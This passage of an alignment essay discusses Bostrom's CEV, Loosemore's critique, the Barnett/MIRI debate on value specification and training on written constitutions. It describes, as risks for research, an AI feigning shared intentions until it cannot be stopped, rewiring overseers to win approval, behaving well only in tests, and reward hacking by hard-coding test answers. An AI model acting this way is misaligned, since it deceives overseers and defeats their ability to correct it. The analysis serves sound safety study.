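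Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) leaves room for moral progress and gives the programmers no more say over the content than anyone else. Bostrom thinks this might reduce the motive to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept CEV, since each expects that people who knew more would agree with them. CEV is also meant to run once and then be replaced by whatever people would wish for, which might be a world government, a set of background rules or nothing at all.

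However, somebody has to decide whose wishes to include. Bostrom suggests starting with all living adults and letting the result determine whether to include anyone else. If the AI acts only where people broadly agree, an ungenerous minority could block protection for those left out, such as animals or digital minds.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would leave more of the choice with individual users and communities, under many centres of oversight. They are writing about current AI systems and worry that a system with hidden moral assumptions could push everyone towards a narrow set of values. CEV could in principle lead to the arrangement they want, but one team would still have chosen that process.

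### Moral rightness and "Do What I Mean"

Idealised human wishes might still be bad, so Bostrom considers telling the AI to do what is morally right and letting it find out what that is. If it concludes there are no moral facts, it could fall back on CEV or shut down. This goal avoids the question of whose wishes count, but it might be terrible for us. If the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the AI might convert everything within reach into machinery for producing pleasure, and kill us in the process.

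A milder version tells the AI to follow CEV as long as it does nothing morally impermissible. That helps if morality imposes only a few basic constraints, but if morality permits only the best act, the AI would do the same as before. Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and other living creatures and use the other hundred billion galaxies for the pleasure machinery. So he too would sometimes put human survival ahead of what the AI found to be morally best, which brings him closer to Davis than the principle of deference suggests.

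Bostrom also considers leaving even the choice between these goals to the AI, by telling it to "Take the nicest action". The dictionary gives several meanings of "nice" that we don't intend, such as being polite or fastidious, so the instruction works only if the AI picks the meaning we had in mind and is motivated to follow it. But then the word "nice" adds almost nothing, and the real instruction is "Do What I Mean". To make that precise, we might tell the AI to do what we would choose if we were smarter and better informed and had more time. This is more or less CEV, and Bostrom acknowledges that the argument has returned to where it started.

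### Does the difficulty come back?

Somebody still has to specify the criterion. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, says the value-learning formula pushes most of the problem back a step, because it is a mystery how we could specify a detailed criterion. Bostrom similarly concedes (p. 218) that terms such as "knowledge" and "grown up farther together" are far from anything programmers could express in code. He suggests that an AI might first need an ordinary adult's command of language.

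Danaher warns in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that even a slight error in a procedure for picking norms could be devastating. How serious the error is depends on where it lies. Suppose the designers forget about friendship. The AI will never value friendship if they wrote its goal directly, but if they used CEV, it can discover that people want friends, and the omission does no harm.

Suppose the definition of "know more" is mistaken, so that the AI predicts what people would want after hearing the most persuasive arguments, sound or not. The AI might then reach almost any conclusion about what we would wish for. CEV tells the AI to interpret its instructions as we would wish, but the AI would use the same faulty method to work out which interpretation that is. CEV can therefore correct mistakes about what people value, but not necessarily mistakes in its own procedure.

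Bostrom is fairly hopeful about this. He thinks the designers need only get close enough, because a superintelligence with sound fundamentals would notice and repair its remaining flaws. He also suggests a check before launch, in which an oracle would predict what the planned AI would do and a human reviewer could veto the plan. The reviewer would have only a few vetoes, so that they couldn't adjust the future to suit their own tastes. This check would make it less necessary to get everything right the first time, but the team would first need a safe and truthful oracle.

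Indirect normativity therefore helps more with one of Bostrom's two original difficulties than with the other. The designers no longer have to know what people ultimately want, but they still have to express a goal in code, and its terms are about as hard to define as "happiness". Having fewer terms to define helps, but Bostrom doesn't show that it is enough.

### Could ethics come from the learning itself?

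Petersen thinks the AI might supply some of what the designers leave out. He argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to clip paper with them. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. An AI whose goal is at all complex will have to learn such details.

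However, it is puzzling how anything could learn a final goal. If the AI corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that the AI can aim for coherence, adjusting its interpretation of the goal and its beliefs until they fit together. He regards Bostrom's formula as a system of this kind.

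Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and books painful operations for those days to save on anaesthetic. This puts her in conflict with her future self, who she knows will want to cancel when the day comes, and she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Software can be copied and altered, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen extends the need to cooperate back to the AI's designers, who wanted useful paperclips, and from them to everyone else. An AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something close to ethical reasoning.

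The extension backwards to the designers' purposes is the weakest step. A daughter may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still decide to be a painter, without being incoherent. An AI could likewise understand its designers' purposes and not adopt them. Bostrom's value learner is also less open-minded than Petersen's argument requires, because it never reconsiders V. If V defines value as whatever one cruel person wants, better reasoning will make the learner better at serving that person.

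Petersen admits that his argument would not apply to an AI with a simple, precisely defined goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he agrees with Bostrom that we should proceed very carefully.

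## Does the argument hold for AI systems that understand ordinary language?

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand us. The AI that puts humanity on a loop of bliss may well know that its programmers meant something else, but its only final goal is to make us happy. It could use that knowledge to pretend to share their intentions until nobody could stop it. An AI that understands English perfectly would therefore refute his argument only if people could use that understanding to shape the AI's goal while they can still change it.

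### Would a superintelligence doubt its own conclusions?

A few months before Bostrom's book came out, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked stories of this kind. Its targets included Muehlhauser, who had suggested that an AI told to maximise happiness might rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

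Loosemore thinks these stories depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which nothing can make the AI doubt its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. But a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where it stopped. When the programmers object to the jars, their objection is evidence that something has gone wrong. Loosemore argues that an AI that knew all this and ignored the programmers would be contradicting itself, and he predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

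One reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, separates doubt about beliefs from doubt about goals. An AI can doubt its beliefs without treating its goal as something that could be mistaken. In the reply's example, the goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a state extracted from training data. The programmers might persuade this AI that the state isn't real happiness, but it would still have no reason to stop, because its goal doesn't mention happiness.

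This answers Loosemore's main argument, though his objection does work against an AI whose goal refers to what its programmers intended. For that AI, as for Bostrom's value learner with its sealed letter, a protest from the programmers is evidence about what the goal is. Loosemore discusses such a design, in which extra code checks the AI's goals against what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had warned that this kind of AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approve, and Loosemore reasonably asks why it would rewire them before asking them. A good check would rule out the rewiring, but somebody has to write it so that approval obtained that way doesn't count, which is another specification problem.

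Loosemore also doubted that a general AI would be a logic engine with a list of goals. He preferred a network in which many weak constraints jointly determine the answer, so that no single badly worded goal can control the outcome. He pointed out that seven billion intelligences of this kind already existed, namely people, while nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind. This part of his paper has held up well, since today's language models are neural networks and nobody writes a utility function into them. But people are an awkward example for him because, as MIRI's researchers observed in 2017, we know what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

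### Can a language model supply the missing definition?

By 2023 people could test some of these ideas on a real system. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that year, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument depends on keeping three achievements apart:

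- An AI understands human values if it can work out what people value.
- People have specified human values if they have a function they can consult to find out how good any outcome is.
- An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett claims that GPT-4 can help us specify human values. He accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to find these values hard to understand, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But an AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas we can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and read the answer. He thought its judgments were approaching those of an average person, and that later models would provide an adequate function to put into a machine. The programmer would then no longer have to define U(*o*) in the formula for expected utility, because the program would describe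 the outcome *o* to a language model and ask for a score.

If this works, it removes much of Bostrom's second difficulty, expressing a value in code, because nobody has to define happiness in terms of memory registers. It helps less with the first, working out what we want, because a model that learns from what people write will also learn their disagreements.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as evidence that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

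Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that the example was about specifying preferences, not about whether the broom understands the word "fill". It is hard to write down preferences over states of the world that would lead a machine maximising them to fill the cauldron without doing serious damage. A broom whose only goal is to be sure the cauldron is full has a reason to keep pouring, much as the paperclip maker has a reason to keep counting. Bensinger is right about the maximiser, but Barnett can fairly answer that people now give AI systems small tasks without writing down such preferences.

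### Why MIRI's researchers were not reassured

In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of our values matters because we have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, and we have no reliable way to get anything into them. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if the machine could work, but they don't address the main problem.

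Bensinger gave a reason to expect training to make an AI better at predicting what people want without making it care about it. A defect of reasoning that stops an AI from understanding psychology will probably cause mistakes in other subjects too, so training for general ability tends to remove the defect. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics, so the same training may not make it care.

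Another participant objected that the trainers decide which mistakes are penalised. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, then the model is penalised as much for behaving badly as for getting the facts wrong. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose programmers want it to make diamonds. Suppose it instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It will earn the same reward as an AI that wants diamonds for their own sake, so the reward can't favour one over the other.

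The objector is right that trainers can apply as much training pressure to behaviour as they like, but the diamond example shows that we can't tell from good behaviour which goal produced it. The example assumes an AI that already has an unrelated long-term goal and can plan around its training. It doesn't show how often training produces such an AI.

Soares doubted that the function Barnett had in mind would be good enough. He argued that it is easy to work out that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre, but hard to find a standard that is still good when a powerful optimiser pursues it. Suppose, for example, that a language model gives a perfect score to one terrible plan in every million and rates the rest correctly. Someone who asks it for advice will almost never come across one of the terrible plans. But an AI that rates a hundred million plans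 and carries out the one with the highest score will find about a hundred of them, and they will outscore every good plan whose score is less than perfect.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgment than a human's. He adds that Yudkowsky's early essays didn't set that standard, because they described the problem as capturing the judgments a person would make. He may be right about the essays, but a judge can be as reliable as a person and still fail in the way the invented numbers illustrate. That failure happens only if somebody builds an AI that searches for whatever scores highest, which a language model answering a question doesn't do.

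Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good at language so early, before it could match people in general science. Barnett suspects that they were pessimistic partly because they expected language ability to come later, since it would be too late to help if it came just before superintelligence. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

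Bensinger still wanted to know how language ability would help people control a superintelligence. One participant suggested making AI systems think out loud in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that MIRI had been interested in this kind of research, but he didn't think it solved a major part of the problem.

### Did Bostrom expect the concepts to come too late?

In November 2025, a similar dispute arose over Bostrom's book. The essayist John David Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AI systems will probably grasp the intent behind their goals some time before they reach superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Bostrom grants that the AI may understand the intent, in a sentence Pressman himself had quoted.

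Pressman answered that he was talking about when the AI would understand. Programmers have to specify the goal before the superintelligence exists. In Bostrom's examples they specify it badly, and they would have used a good representation of happiness if they'd had one. So Bostrom must have expected that they wouldn't have one until the AI was superintelligent or had otherwise stopped accepting corrections. Pressman thinks events have proved this wrong, because developers can now start from a neural network that represents happiness well enough not to confuse it with tiny smiling faces.

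Habryka is right about the sentence. Pressman has better support in chapter 12, where Bostrom asks how anyone could define happiness in programming primitives. But Pressman's inference goes too far because, as another participant noted, Bostrom may have expected an early AI to have the concept of happiness in a form that programmers couldn't use.

Bostrom also directly discussed the possibility that an AI could acquire human concepts while people can still change its goal. Motivational scaffolding makes sense only if this happens. In 2014 this was a hope, but Pressman can now point to systems that have these concepts and that people can still retrain.

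Pressman doesn't think this guarantees success. He expects bad results if developers simply train an AI to get high scores from a language model. But he thinks a problem that nobody knew how to approach even in principle has become "merely tricky". Bostrom said in May 2026 that today's systems have human concepts, and that this gives alignment research more starting points.

### Training on written principles

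Developers already use those starting points. They first train a model to predict text, which teaches it concepts such as harm and honesty, and then train it to behave as a document describes. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. They can also have a model judge which of two answers better fits the principles, and reward the kind of answer it chooses.

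OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but leaves most decisions to the model's judgment.

These documents are direct specifications in the sense that developers explicitly state how the AI should behave. But they work more like a legal system than like code. A language model can supply much of the common sense that Bostrom credited to judges, so it is unlikely to misread a simple request for coffee. Developers can also revise the document and retrain the model, at least while the model doesn't resist.

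Training still has to turn the words in the document into the model's motives, and the resulting motives may differ from what the authors wrote, just as the machinery of Asimov's robot on Mercury didn't match the ranking of its laws. So the authors specify the content directly but depend on a learning process to instill it in the model.

They also leave part of the first difficulty to the model. If two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, the model has to choose, and the authors may not know in advance which it will choose.

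*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Model Spec, says the document has a problem central to Asimov's fictional future. It doubts that telling a model to "do what I mean" ultimately avoids the problem, though it grants that language models are good at this and that it helps.

An AI might be safe even if its motives don't capture everything we value. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that safety will depend mostly on an AI's motives to reject opportunities for "rogue" behaviour. The AI would only have to behave safely whenever it actually met such an opportunity. It wouldn't have to want the same long-term future as we do or have especially human-like concepts.

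Like Davis's minimum standard, this requires much less than a complete account of human values. The motive also applies to the AI's own actions, so it doesn't make the AI search for the outcome with the highest score. But developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it refuses. They have to judge from simulations and milder temptations, and an AI that could tell these from a real opportunity might behave well only in the tests.

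### When the goal is a coded score

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score, where Bostrom's second difficulty recurs almost unchanged. Suppose a model has to write code that sorts lists, and its reward is the number of tests the code passes, out of ten. An honest attempt with a small bug passes nine. In what researchers call reward hacking, the model instead writes code that recognises the ten test lists and prints stored answers, which passes all ten tests but can't sort any other list.

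It resembles perverse instantiation on a small scale. The model may understand what "sort this list" means, but training strengthens whatever earned the reward. Developers could have a second model read the code and judge whether it does what they intended. That should catch the stored answers, but training would then reward the first model for writing whatever the second one accepts, which is the danger Pressman saw in training an AI to get high scores from a language model.

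Reward hacking supports Bostrom's distrust of training by reward, and it doesn't require an AI clever enough to take over its own reward signal. But it also appears in systems that people can still correct. Developers who notice the stored answers can write better tests and retrain the model, whereas the AI in Bostrom's story about the project's sponsor reveals its flaw only when it is too late to correct it.

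Paul Christiano, who invented the now common method of training language models on human ratings, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that corrections such as fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence. The hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. People would then have to judge whether that solution was sound, and the systems helping them would have been trained by the same methods that Christiano doubts can control a superintelligence.
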